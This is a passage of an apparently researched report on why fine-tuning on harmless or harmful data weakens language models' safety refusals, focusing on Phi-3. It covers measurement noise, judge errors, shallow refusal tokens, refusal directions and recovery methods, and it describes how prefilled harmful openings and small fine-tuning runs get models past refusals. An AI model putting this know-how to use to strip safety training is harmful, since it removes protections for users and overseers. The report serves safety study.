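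The effect of fine-tuning varies even for a single model and dataset. Cao and colleagues repeated each training job three times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines chance elements such as the order of the examples. The attack success rates of the three versions typically differed by 5 percentage points, and in one case by 26. Training settings also matter. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, better settings cut unsafe answers from 16% to about 5% in Llama models. Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI systems, lists Phi-3 among the models that become less safe at high learning rates. The Dolly results for Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini come from one fine-tuned version of each, so another seed could have given a noticeably different toxicity rate.

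## How far can the safety measurements be trusted?

Fine-tuning the same model twice on the same data produces two slightly different models, and their safety scores can differ noticeably. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) measured this variation in Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. The researchers trained each model separately on Dolly and on an equally large sample of Alpaca, each with 14,624 examples and no safety-related questions. They used LoRA, saved a copy of the model after each of five epochs, and repeated every training run with five random seeds. Including a side experiment in which Llama trained on answers it had written itself, they produced 150 fine-tuned versions.

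Each version responded to 440 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a test set that covers 44 kinds of risk. SORRY-Bench's own judge model, trained on human labels, classified whether each response fulfilled the request.

Fine-tuning on Dolly or Alpaca made both models substantially more compliant regardless of the seed, but the size of the increase varied between seeds. The largest difference was for Llama after four epochs on Dolly, where the attack success rate was 73% with one seed and 82% with another, a gap of about 40 of the 440 requests. A developer who trains only once cannot tell where their result falls in the range across seeds.

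Part of that spread came from temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a token other than the most probable one. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, and at 0.7, a common choice, its answers vary between attempts. Fraser and colleagues ran the whole test five times on the same model at 0.7 and got a different rate each time. The range was wider for fine-tuned models than for the originals. When they asked one fine-tuned Llama twice to insult Asian students, it criticized the user the first time and wrote a racist attack the second.

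Llama complied more often on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, but the results for different seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with only one fine-tuned version might have concluded the opposite. Temperature made no visible difference for Mistral.

The exact figures may not apply to a model like Phi-3-mini. Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but their footnotes link to the pretrained versions, which would have had much less safety training to lose.

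### Sampling error

A test set is only a sample of the requests that users might make, and another sample would give a somewhat different rate. The rise in Phi-3-mini's toxicity rate from 3.5% to 6.6%, which Hawkins and colleagues measured on 2,400 prompts, shows how much this matters. For two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each measured on $n$ prompts, the usual 95% interval for the difference is

$$(p_2 - p_1) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

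With Phi's numbers, the part after the ± sign is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.035 \times 0.965}{2400} + \frac{0.066 \times 0.934}{2400}} \approx 0.012,$$

or 1.2 percentage points. The interval runs from about 1.9 to 4.3 points, so chance in the choice of prompts is a poor explanation for the rise. If the same two rates had come from 100 prompts, the margin would be about 6 points and the interval would run from −3 to +9. It would include zero, and the result would be compatible with no change at all.

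This calculation treats the two sets of outputs as independent samples, although both versions of Phi answered the same prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends using the difference on each prompt instead. The same prompts are usually easy or hard for both models, so much of the variation between prompts cancels out and the interval becomes narrower. The amount of narrowing depends on how many prompts changed in each direction, which can't be worked out from the two totals. If every prompt that led to toxic text from the released Phi-3-mini also did so with the fine-tuned one, the interval would shrink to roughly 2.4 to 3.8 points.

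The formula also works badly for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests and found that, with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals for a single model contained the true rate only about 92.5% of the time. If a model produces no toxic text on 100 prompts, the formula gives an interval from 0 to 0, as if the result were certain. The Wilson interval, one of the replacements they recommend, runs from 0 to about 3.7% for the same result.

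Researchers can calculate in advance how small a change their test is likely to detect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) defines the smallest detectable change as the one a test would find 80% of the time, which is 2.8 times the standard error (the square root in the formula above). By that rule, detecting a rise from 3.5% to 6.6% takes about 780 prompts if the samples are independent. For Kaplan's own set of 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable change was 11 to 23 points. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many prompts.

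None of these intervals includes the variation between training runs, which adds to the uncertainty.

### Harmfulness over five epochs

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, a later study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues from the same Canadian institution, varied more conditions at once. The researchers fine-tuned the released versions of two Llama models (1 and 8 billion parameters) and two Qwen models (4 and 8 billion). The five datasets were Alpaca, school mathematics problems (GSM8k), science questions with worked reasoning (Science10k), multiple-choice science questions (ARC), and true-or-false questions about a passage (BoolQ).

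The researchers trained each model on each dataset with four LoRA settings, using a rank of 16 or 64 and changing either a few matrices per layer or all of them. After each of the five epochs in a run, they tested the model on 1,840 unsafe prompts from four collections and used Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for unsafe content, to label the answers.

Harmfulness generally rose in the first two epochs and then fell back. By the fifth epoch, only the 1-billion-parameter Llama was more harmful on average than before training. The researchers do not know why safety recovered.

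The last epoch usually also gave the best accuracy on the task, so developers would most likely use the model from that epoch. A test after a single epoch, like the one on Phi-3-mini and Dolly, may therefore measure a model when its safety is near its worst, though nobody seems to have checked whether Phi recovers in the same way.

The next table gives the harmfulness rate of the most accurate version for each model and dataset. It leaves out Alpaca, which has no standard measure of accuracy.

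| Training data | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
| GSM8k | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Science10k | 10.8% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| ARC | 10.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |
| BoolQ | 17.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |

### Single letters that a classifier called unsafe

The most alarming figures in the table are for the Qwen models trained on ARC. Qwen-4B's share of unsafe answers rose from 27.0% to 48.7% (from about 497 answers to about 897), and Qwen-8B's rose from 6.8% to 35.8%. When the researchers read the answers, they found that many were harmless. Each target answer in ARC is one letter, such as "C", and the models had learned to reply that way to everything, including requests for help with a crime. Llama Guard labelled many of these letters unsafe, probably because its training had included nothing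 like them.

Much of the apparent rise was a false alarm, because a single-letter reply doesn't help anyone commit a crime. The models had lost the ability to hold a conversation, which is a serious but different fault. Llama Guard also wrongly labelled a one-word reply unsafe when a Llama-8B trained on BoolQ answered "FALSE" to a request for help with destroying the evidence of a murder.

To find incoherent answers, the researchers measured perplexity, which is a number for how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

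$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the measuring model gives to each token. A perplexity of 20 means that the measuring model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The researchers used GPT-2, an old and small OpenAI model. Among the versions of Qwen-4B, those with higher perplexity also tended to have higher harmfulness scores, a warning that the scores partly reflected incoherence.

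Classifiers also make mistakes on fluent text. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 marked some refusals as unsafe because they named the harmful subject, for instance when a model declined to help make a firearm untraceable. On answers from Phi-3.5-mini, Llama Guard and a Qwen judge model had an agreement score of 0.028, close to the zero expected from chance. (Such scores can be low even when two judges usually give the same label, if nearly all the answers are safe.)

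Judges can also make the opposite error and miss harmful answers. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that when they changed the style of the answers in a test set, the share of harmful answers a judge missed could rise by as much as 24 percentage points.

Kaplan argues that a judge's biases matter less in a before-and-after comparison because they cancel out if they stay the same, which is a good reason to use one judge throughout. But fine-tuning often changes the length and style of a model's answers, so the judge may make different mistakes on the two versions. The Qwen results on ARC are an extreme example, because the judge was given ordinary sentences before training and single letters afterwards.

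### Refusal, harmfulness and the choice of test

Even with a perfect judge, a safety score depends on how a bad answer is defined. Vishnubhotla and colleagues scored the models trained on Alpaca for harmfulness with Llama Guard and for compliance with the SORRY-Bench judge. Compliance was generally higher, because a model can respond to an unsafe request without giving harmful help. The two scores agreed better for larger models. For the smallest Llama, they often moved in opposite directions, with harmfulness falling between the first and fifth epochs while compliance rose overall.

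This may help explain why the two Canadian studies disagree about longer training. Fraser and colleagues measured the rate of compliance, which rose or stayed high with more epochs. The studies also differed in other ways, including a tenfold gap in learning rate.

Responses that count as compliance can differ widely in toxicity. Fraser and colleagues asked their fine-tuned models for insults to use on a mother-in-law over her vote. Llama produced a harmless, rambling sentence about the economy, while Mistral wrote a list of obscene insults. The judge counted both as compliance, but a toxicity classifier scored Llama's response 0.04 out of 1 and Mistral's 0.90.

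Counting only refusals can make a fine-tuned model look safer even when some of its answers have become more harmful. After GPT-4o-mini was fine-tuned through OpenAI's own service, it complied with fewer of the harmful requests than before, but some of its answers to requests for hate speech were more toxic than any from the original model.

The choice of prompts can also reverse a conclusion. After training on GSM8k, Llama-8B was much less harmful than before on the SORRY-Bench prompts but more harmful on 500 prompts from BeaverTails, another public collection. Llama Guard labelled the answers in both cases. Vishnubhotla and colleagues chose those 500 prompts because GPT-4o classified the user's intent as harmful, so they may be more blatant on average than the SORRY-Bench prompts.

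According to *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, the measured effect of fine-tuning on safety depends heavily on the language of both the test prompts and the training data. An English test may therefore miss a safety problem that a Phi variant made for Italian or Japanese has in that language.

### What a sound comparison needs

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) argues that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable judges sometimes make fair comparison impossible. Measuring how fine-tuning changed a single model is easier, because the developer can test the versions from before and after fine-tuning under the same conditions.

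The released and fine-tuned models should get the same prompts in the same chat template (the markup that separates the user's words from the model's), with the same system prompt and the same decoding settings, such as temperature and maximum length. For newer models, the setting that controls whether they reason step by step before answering should also match. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on correct medical advice. With reasoning off, the fine-tuned model's refusal rate on harmful requests was 31 percentage points lower than the released model's. With reasoning on, it was 9 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance with 35 requests. Both results came from the same weights, so a developer who tests with reasoning on and then turns it off to save money may get a much less cautious model.

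Lowering the temperature to 0 makes a test more repeatable, but Miller advises against doing so just to reduce noise. The test then measures behavior that differs from what people will see when they use the model. It is better to run each prompt several times at the temperature the model will have in use.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, did this with 876 harmful prompts and four released models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, collecting 20 answers to each prompt at various temperatures. Between 18% and 28% of the prompts got different labels on different attempts. Some labels changed even at temperature 0, partly because of small numerical differences in the hardware and partly because the judge model sometimes gave different labels to identical answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, a single answer matched the majority label for its prompt 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3%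 at temperature 1.

Sampling more answers to the same prompts does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from having too few prompts, nor does it measure how much results vary between training runs. To measure that variation, the developer has to train the model again with different seeds. The results won't always differ as much as they did for Fraser and colleagues. Kaplan's repeated runs agreed within their margins of error, although those margins were fairly wide.

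Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring perplexity alongside every safety score. A simpler precaution is to give the judge a third label for answers that are neither safe nor unsafe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) used the label "invalid", which GPT-4o gave to 94 of 311 Swahili answers from Llama-3-8B and to none of the English ones. With only two labels, GPT-4o would have had to count all 94 as safe or unsafe. If a model is meant to answer only multiple-choice questions, it also makes sense to test it with harmful requests in that form, since a model that can no longer write a paragraph may still pick a harmful option.

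People should read a sample of the answers, which can be fairly small, without seeing the judge's labels. For *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), one person labelled 185 responses, deliberately including many unsafe ones. That person's labels for unsafe compliance agreed with the judge's at a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

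The reviewers need to see answers from the fine-tuned model, because a judge that works well on the released model's answers may fail on the fine-tuned model's new style. Those answers should also cover several kinds of request, because *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds judges less reliable on subjective criteria and on subtler kinds of harm.

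Finally, safety scores should appear alongside accuracy on the task. Training on BoolQ raised the smallest Llama's accuracy from 42% to 87%, but its harmfulness also rose, from 9.4% to 17.1%. Llama-8B gained 26 points of accuracy on Science10k and became slightly less harmful. A developer needs both numbers to decide whether the first model is worth using and to see that the second improved on both measures. Without the accuracy figure, a model that training barely changed would look like a success because it would keep its safety score.

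## What happens inside a model when its refusals weaken?

An attack success rate measures a model's answers, not what changed inside the model to produce them. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why harmless training weakens refusals, involving the training objective, the first words of an answer, or the geometry of the weights. More than one may be true. Researchers disagree most about whether fine-tuning erases what safety training taught the model or only stops it from affecting the output. This matters to developers because refusals should be easy to restore if the model still has what it learned.

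### Catastrophic forgetting

A neural network trained on something new tends to lose behaviour it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals in this way because its objective has no term for preserving them.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found what looks like forgetting after long training. They fully fine-tuned the released Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 Alpaca examples and tested it on HEx-PHI, the set of harmful instructions from the 2023 experiments with Alpaca and Dolly. The attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 71.2%. The model also lost much of the ability MMLU measures, as its accuracy there fell from 68.6% to 28.0%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

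Forgetting explains why refusals can decline, but not why they decline so early and so fast. In a shorter run of only 100 examples, the attack success rate reached 75.4%, while MMLU accuracy fell to 55.0%, a third of the drop in the longer run. The other explanations are meant to account for the early, rapid loss of refusals.

### The first few words of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that safety training mainly changes how an answer begins. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its replies to 96.1% of the HEx-PHI instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a released version of Gemma-7B began 96.7% of its replies with "I am unable".

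Such openings strongly affect what follows. When the researchers made the pretrained Llama-2-7B, which has no safety training, start its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", its share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, because text that opens with a refusal normally continues as one. When an answer already contained the start of a harmful reply, even the safety-trained models often continued it, and their rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% as that start got longer.

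The researchers also compared released and pretrained models token by token along harmful answers. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_t = \sum_{v} p_{\text{released}}(v) \log \frac{p_{\text{released}}(v)}{p_{\text{pretrained}}(v)},$$

where $v$ runs over all the tokens that could come next at position $t$. It is zero when both models make the same prediction. For both Llama and Gemma it was much larger at the first few tokens than later on, so safety training had left most of the harmful answer about as likely as before, given its opening. Ordinary safety data would produce this pattern, since people don't write example answers that begin by helping with a crime and then change course.

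A small worked example shows how fragile this arrangement could be. Suppose a model has only two ways to open its reply to a dangerous request, refusing and complying, and let $z$ be the log-odds of refusing, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The probability of a refusal is then

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

At $z = 3$ the model refuses 95% of the time. If fine-tuning lowers $z$ to −1, the model refuses 27% of the time, and the rest of each answer follows from its opening. At temperature 0, the model always takes the more probable opening, so the same shift changes it from always refusing to always complying. A model that started at $z = 7$ would still refuse 95% of the time after a shift of this size.

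Qi and colleagues suggest how harmless data might cause such a shift. Chat models give very high probability to stock openings like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the target answers in many datasets start directly with the answer. If the model gives the first target token a probability of 0.001, that token adds 6.9 to the loss, while a later token with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11. The gradients are therefore largest at the start of the answer, and the updates may also change how refusals begin.

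The timing fits this hypothesis. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on SQL Create Context, a dataset of questions to turn into database queries. The model's attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 13.6% in the first ten updates, but was still only 14.9% after more than 600. With SAMSum, a dataset of chat summaries, the rate was 22.1% after ten updates and 25.5% at the end of training.

The same paper contains the best evidence that shallow refusals do not fully explain the damage. The table shows attack success rates after full fine-tuning. "Warm-up" means the learning rate rose gradually over the first ten updates.

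| Training data | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-2-7B-Chat, with warm-up | Gemma-1.1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 1.5% | – | 1.8% |
| SAMSum | 23.4% | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 3.3% | 2.9% | 2.9% |

Gemma's refusals began in the same rigid way as Llama's, but harmless training hardly affected them, perhaps because Gemma's learning rate was a quarter of Llama's. For Llama, learning-rate warm-up alone removed most of the damage from the first two datasets, using the same examples and without reducing task performance. Harmless data seems to do much harm only when refusals are shallow and the early updates are large.

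The researchers also tried a penalty on changes to the first few tokens, which should protect refusals if they depend on those tokens. With SQL Create Context, the penalty alone kept the attack success rate at 2.0%. With SAMSum, it had almost no effect until they added warm-up.

### Few directions and few weights

Other researchers have looked for refusal in the model's internal numbers. The model represents each token as a list of numbers. Every layer adds to that list, and the running total is called the residual stream. A "direction" in the residual stream is a fixed pattern of numbers that a token's list can contain more or less strongly. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction mediates refusal.

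*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wei and colleagues (2024) similarly traced much of a model's safety to about 3% of its weights. Changing those weights made safety collapse, while changing a random 3% had a negligible effect.

If refusal depends on so little of the model, damage to that small part could disable it. But a random update would rarely change that part much. Springer and colleagues prove that, on average, a fraction $d/n$ of a random update's squared length lies in any given set of $d$ directions, where $n$ is the number of weights. If refusals were sensitive to 1,000 directions among Phi-3-mini's 3.8 billion weights, that fraction would be about one in four million. Harmless training affects refusals far more often than random updates would, so its updates can't be random with respect to those directions.

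A missing refusal direction does not fully explain why a damaged model stops refusing. Lee and colleagues tested a Llama-3.1-8B model that had lost its refusals after training on harmful data. Putting the refusal direction back restored little of the refusal behavior, while copying over a healthy model's complete internal state restored it.

### Safety basins and curved paths

Loss-landscape explanations treat a model's weights as a position on a map and its rate of unsafe answers as the height at that point. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) started from the released versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B and moved their weights in random directions by increasing amounts. They tested each altered model with 80 harmful requests and counted an answer as unsafe if it contained no refusal phrase.

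All four models stayed as safe as before while their weights were within some distance of the released ones, but beyond it they became unsafe almost at once. Their general abilities declined gradually. Peng and colleagues call the region where safety holds steady a "safety basin" and argue that fine-tuning breaks safety when it moves the model out of it. This would explain sudden losses of safety. However, the fine-tuning they analysed used harmful examples, so their results don't show that ordinary training moves a model out of the basin.

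The size of a basin in random directions is also a poor guide to how far fine-tuning can safely go. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) derives a lower bound on safety that depends on the distance between the fine-tuned and original weights. Its example is Qwen2.5-7B, which kept an average safety score of at least 0.9 under random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 on every weight. With about 7 billion weights, noise of that kind has a total length of

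$$0.003 \times \sqrt{7 \times 10^9} \approx 250.$$

Lee and colleagues used harmful training to remove all explicit refusals from Llama-3.1-8B. The training moved each adapted matrix a distance of about 0.6, or roughly 10 at most for the whole model. A short move in a bad direction appears to do more damage than a much longer random one, though the comparison is rough because the two models differ.

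Springer and colleagues offer a reason why harmless training might find the bad directions. Near the released weights, they approximate the loss of safety caused by a change $\Delta\theta$ as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta,$$

where the matrix $F$ measures how sensitive the model's safe answers are to each direction of change. They assume that a few directions account for nearly all of this sensitivity and that the training gradient at first points almost entirely away from them. As the weights move, though, the gradient turns, and it can turn towards the sensitive directions.

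A toy model with two weights shows the effect. Let $a$ matter only for the new task, let $b$ matter for safety, and let the fine-tuning loss be $-a - c\,ab$ for some constant $c$. At the start, $a = b = 0$ and the gradient has no component along $b$, so the first step changes only $a$. But once $a$ has grown, increasing $b$ reduces the loss too. After a short training time $t$,

$$a \approx t, \qquad b \approx \tfrac{1}{2} c\, t^2.$$

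If the safety loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda b^2$, where $\lambda$ is the sensitivity along $b$, it equals $\tfrac{1}{8}\lambda c^2 t^4$, so doubling the training time $t$ multiplies the loss by 16. Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this fourth-power law for early training.

The proof assumes that the gradient in real models turns towards the sensitive directions. The researchers did not measure how strongly it turns because that would take too much computation. Their main experiments tested an "overlap score", the size of the finished weight change in the sensitive directions, rather than the fourth-power law. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets, from chat summaries to openly harmful examples. In full fine-tuning, the score mostly separated the more damaging datasets from the less damaging ones, apart from one selection of Alpaca examples. With LoRA,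 the relationship between the score and the damage was unclear.

A high score means that the weights ended up somewhere sensitive, but they might have moved straight there from the first step instead of following a curved path. The results also fit poorly with the claim that the damage is unavoidable, because LoRA training on chat summaries or mathematics problems left the Llama model's average harmfulness score almost unchanged, at 1.10 out of 5 compared with 1.11 before training.

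### A refusal signal that loses out

Guo and colleagues measured both the weights and what the model computes. They studied three versions each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B: the released model, one with extra training on 256 safety examples, and one with extra training on about 10,000. The versions with extra training complied with none of the HEx-PHI instructions.

Full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, which took only 25 updates, raised the attack success rate of those two Llama versions to 85.7% and 59.6%. Training on Dolly gave similar results. Random examples were enough, so the researchers didn't have to select ones that conflicted with safety. The attack success rate of a Llama version they had aligned with DPO, the method Microsoft used for Phi-3, rose from 0% to 67.0%.

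To see which weights the refusals depended on, the researchers used Fisher information. Take a harmful prompt and a suitable refusal, and let $g$ be the gradient of the log-probability that the model gives to that refusal. If the weights move a tiny distance in a direction $v$, the log-probability changes at the rate $g \cdot v$. The Fisher matrix $F$ is the average of $g g^{\top}$ over many examples, so

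$$v^{\top} F v = \text{average of } (g \cdot v)^2.$$

The eigenvalues of $F$ measure sensitivity in the most sensitive direction, the next most sensitive, and so on. A large eigenvalue means that a small step in its direction strongly changes how likely the refusals are. Guo and colleagues call the largest eigenvalue "sharpness". They computed it separately for each weight matrix in each layer, once with 100 safety prompts and refusals and once with 100 questions and correct answers from SciQ, a set of science questions.

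Before the extra safety training, the most sensitive direction accounted for an average of 49.1% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27.1% for science answers. In the next-to-last layer, it accounted for 71.8% and 22.3%. The extra safety training reduced the sharpness for refusals by a factor of about 100 in most layers. After training on the 100 Alpaca examples, sharpness fell further in the middle layers, but in the last layer it rose 11.2-fold in the matrix that writes the feed-forward block's output back into the residual stream. In a parallel experiment with a model trained on science questions, sharpness in the last layer rose only about 1.2-fold.

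These measurements have some weaknesses. The refusal texts resemble one another much more than the science answers do, and that alone may explain why the refusal gradients point in similar directions. The difference in concentration is also smaller by another of the paper's measures, which estimates 8 important directions for refusals and 11 for science answers.

A more serious problem is that Guo and colleagues used fixed refusals as the target answers, whereas a proper Fisher matrix uses answers drawn from the model itself. With fixed targets, the gradients become large whenever the model gives the targets a low probability. In the two-opening example above, with the log-odds as the only weight, the measure with a fixed refusal is $(1-p)^2$, which rises about 240-fold when the chance of refusing drops from 95% to 27%. The proper measure, $p(1-p)$, rises about fourfold. Some of the 11.2-fold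 increase may therefore reflect only that refusals had become less likely. This would not explain why sharpness rose in the last layer while it fell in the middle ones.

The researchers then used a "logit lens", which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream after each layer, as if the network ended there. At the first position of the answer, they compared the score of the strongest refusal word with that of the strongest compliance word. In the safety-trained Llama, the refusal score rose above the compliance score in the late layers. After the Alpaca training, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher. This suggests that the refusal signal survived the training but was weaker than the compliance signal.

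### Restoring refusals with ten examples

If fine-tuning leaves the refusal signal in place, a little training should restore refusals. Guo and colleagues found that training on ten safety examples reduced the attack success rate to 0% in both model families after a fine-tuning run on 100 examples. Fifty safety examples were enough after a run on 5,000.

They also partly restored the refusals without any training by starting each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". This reduced the attack success rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in one damaged Llama version and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the other. They conclude that harmless training mainly disrupts the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it, and does not erase what the model needs in order to refuse.

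The effect of the opening phrase only weakly supports that conclusion, because Qi and colleagues got an even larger reduction, from 68.6% to 2.1%, in a pretrained Llama-2 that had no safety training to preserve.

Recovery from ten examples is better evidence, but the examples may have either restored a distinction between harmful and harmless requests or taught the model to refuse more requests of every kind. Guo and colleagues checked general abilities after recovery and found mostly small changes, although one Llama version fell from 66.5% to 55.8% on reading questions. They report no test of over-refusal, such as XSTest, which could have distinguished between these explanations.

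Separate evidence suggests that models still recognise harm after losing their refusals. Lee and colleagues trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using an undamaged model's internal states, then applied it unchanged to the damaged model. They tested six released models this way, each damaged by fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. The probe had a 75% to 99.5% chance of scoring a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. Cao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for models fine-tuned on harmless data.

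Lee and colleagues found that pretrained models with no safety training separated the same prompts almost as well as their released counterparts. The ability to recognise harm therefore comes largely from pretraining, and its survival does not show that the effects of safety training survive. They also found that the ranking of prompts survived in damaged models, but the scores had often shifted so far that the probe's original cut-off between harmful and harmless did little better than chance.

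### Did the last layer cause the failure?

Guo and colleagues locate the failure in the last layer, based partly on an experiment called activation patching. They ran the healthy and the damaged Llama on the same prompt, copied the healthy model's internal state at the first position of the answer into the damaged model at a chosen layer, and let the damaged model finish the computation. They then measured how far refusal words led compliance words at that position. Copying the state after the last layer restored 96.9% of the healthy model's lead.

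This number adds very little, because the model computes its output from the last layer's state with only a normalisation and one matrix multiplication. Replacing that whole state with the healthy model's therefore nearly replaces the output itself. The result should be close to 100% wherever the damage occurred, even if every changed weight were in the first layer. The missing 3.1% presumably comes from changes that training made to the final output step. The reverse experiment, in which a damaged state removed the healthy model's refusals, has the same problem. Lee and colleagues treat this last-layer transfer as a ceiling and compare the effect of copying at other layers with it.

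A more informative measurement is the earliest layer at which a healthy state is enough to produce a refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, Lee and colleagues found that this layer was about halfway up, at layer 15 or 17 of 32 depending on the set of runs. Given a healthy state at that point, the damaged model could still produce a refusal using its own altered upper layers. It should have failed to do so if those layers had lost the ability to turn recognition into refusal.

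The two studies don't contradict each other outright. Guo and colleagues found that patching had less effect in earlier layers, but they replaced the state at only one position, so later layers could still draw on damaged states from the rest of the prompt. Lee and colleagues replaced the states for the whole prompt and answer. They also used harmful training data and LoRA, whereas Guo and colleagues used harmless data and full fine-tuning. Nobody seems to have patched the whole prompt and answer in a model damaged by harmless data.

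Lee and colleagues also tested whether refusal is always located at the halfway point. They kept every layer up to that depth unchanged and repeated the harmful training. After 100 examples, explicit refusals still disappeared, and the earliest layer from which a healthy state could restore them moved up to layer 27 or 28. The damage had occurred in layers that training could still change. Its location therefore depends partly on how the model was fine-tuned, and the same may be true of the concentration that Guo and colleagues measured in the last layer.

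### Is there a separate safety subspace?

Several of these explanations assume that safety occupies a small region of its own among the possible directions of change. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a region in five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters and did not find one. (Guo and colleagues cite the study among those that place safety in a low-dimensional subspace, although it argues against a distinct one.)

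Ponkshe and colleagues compared the weights of each pretrained model with those of its released version and extracted the directions in which post-training had changed the weights most. They then fine-tuned the released models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers. Harmful training did not use the extracted directions more than mathematics training did, which is evidence against the directions being specific to safety. Keeping only the part of an update that lay in those directions preserved more of its effect than keeping an equal part in random directions, for both better mathematics and more harmful answers.

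The researchers also trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples and removed the part of the update that lay in the extracted directions. This reduced harmfulness, but it also reduced the gain in mathematics. Any training seemed to have a large effect in these directions. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they repeated the analysis with models that had received only safety training after pretraining, including a version trained with DPO.

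This result does not directly refute Guo and colleagues or Springer and colleagues, because Ponkshe and colleagues measured where training had moved the weights, while the Fisher measurements show where a small movement would change the refusals. Refusals could be very sensitive to a few directions that mathematics and summarising also use. That would largely resolve the puzzle about random updates. Harmless training would disturb refusals because it needs the same directions, and the gradient wouldn't have to turn towards them, as Springer and colleagues propose it does.

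Ponkshe and colleagues also found that the internal states produced by two sets of harmful prompts were not always more similar to each other than to those produced by mathematics problems. This does not necessarily contradict the successful probes or the finding of a single refusal direction, because the methods measure different things. Ponkshe and colleagues compared the patterns that account for most of the variation among prompts, such as subject or style. A probe can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones using a single direction that contributes little to the total variation.

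### Which explanations fit together, and what researchers have tested on Phi

Forgetting, shallow refusals and sensitive weights are compatible explanations, because each describes a different part of the same process. The fine-tuning objective does nothing to preserve refusals, changes along a few weight directions can affect them strongly, and a modest change in the first word can decide the whole answer. All three explanations are consistent with the model still being able to recognise harm. Researchers still disagree about whether the failure lies in the last layer, and whether harmless training uses the sensitive directions from the start or reaches them by a curved path.

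There is very little evidence from Phi on any of these points. Lee and colleagues trained a version of Phi-3-mini in one experiment, again with 100 harmful examples. It refused at least 99% of harmful requests before training and about 1% afterwards. Earlier research had identified layers 11 to 15 of the model's 32 as especially important for safety. When Lee and colleagues kept those layers unchanged during training, the model still refused only 1% to 5% of harmful requests. When they instead kept the same number of layers unchanged elsewhere in the model, it refused 0% to 3%. So in Phi too, harmful training could remove refusals without changing the layers that researchers had linked to safety.

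That experiment doesn't show what happens with harmless data, and none of these studies measured Phi's early-token changes, Fisher information or recovery from a few examples. Qi and colleagues and Ponkshe and colleagues made comparisons that require a model's pretrained version. Outsiders can't make those comparisons for Phi-3 or Phi-3.5 because Microsoft never published the pretrained versions. Guo and colleagues' methods, including the ten-example recovery test, need only a released model and its fine-tuned copy, so anyone with the weights of Phi-3-mini could apply them.

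## Which training data and settings do the most damage?

Fine-tuning on harmless data can leave a model's refusals almost intact or remove most of them. The result depends on both the examples and the training settings, including the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Most studies vary the examples or the settings but not both, which may explain some of the contradictions between their results.

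### Harmless examples that resemble harmful ones

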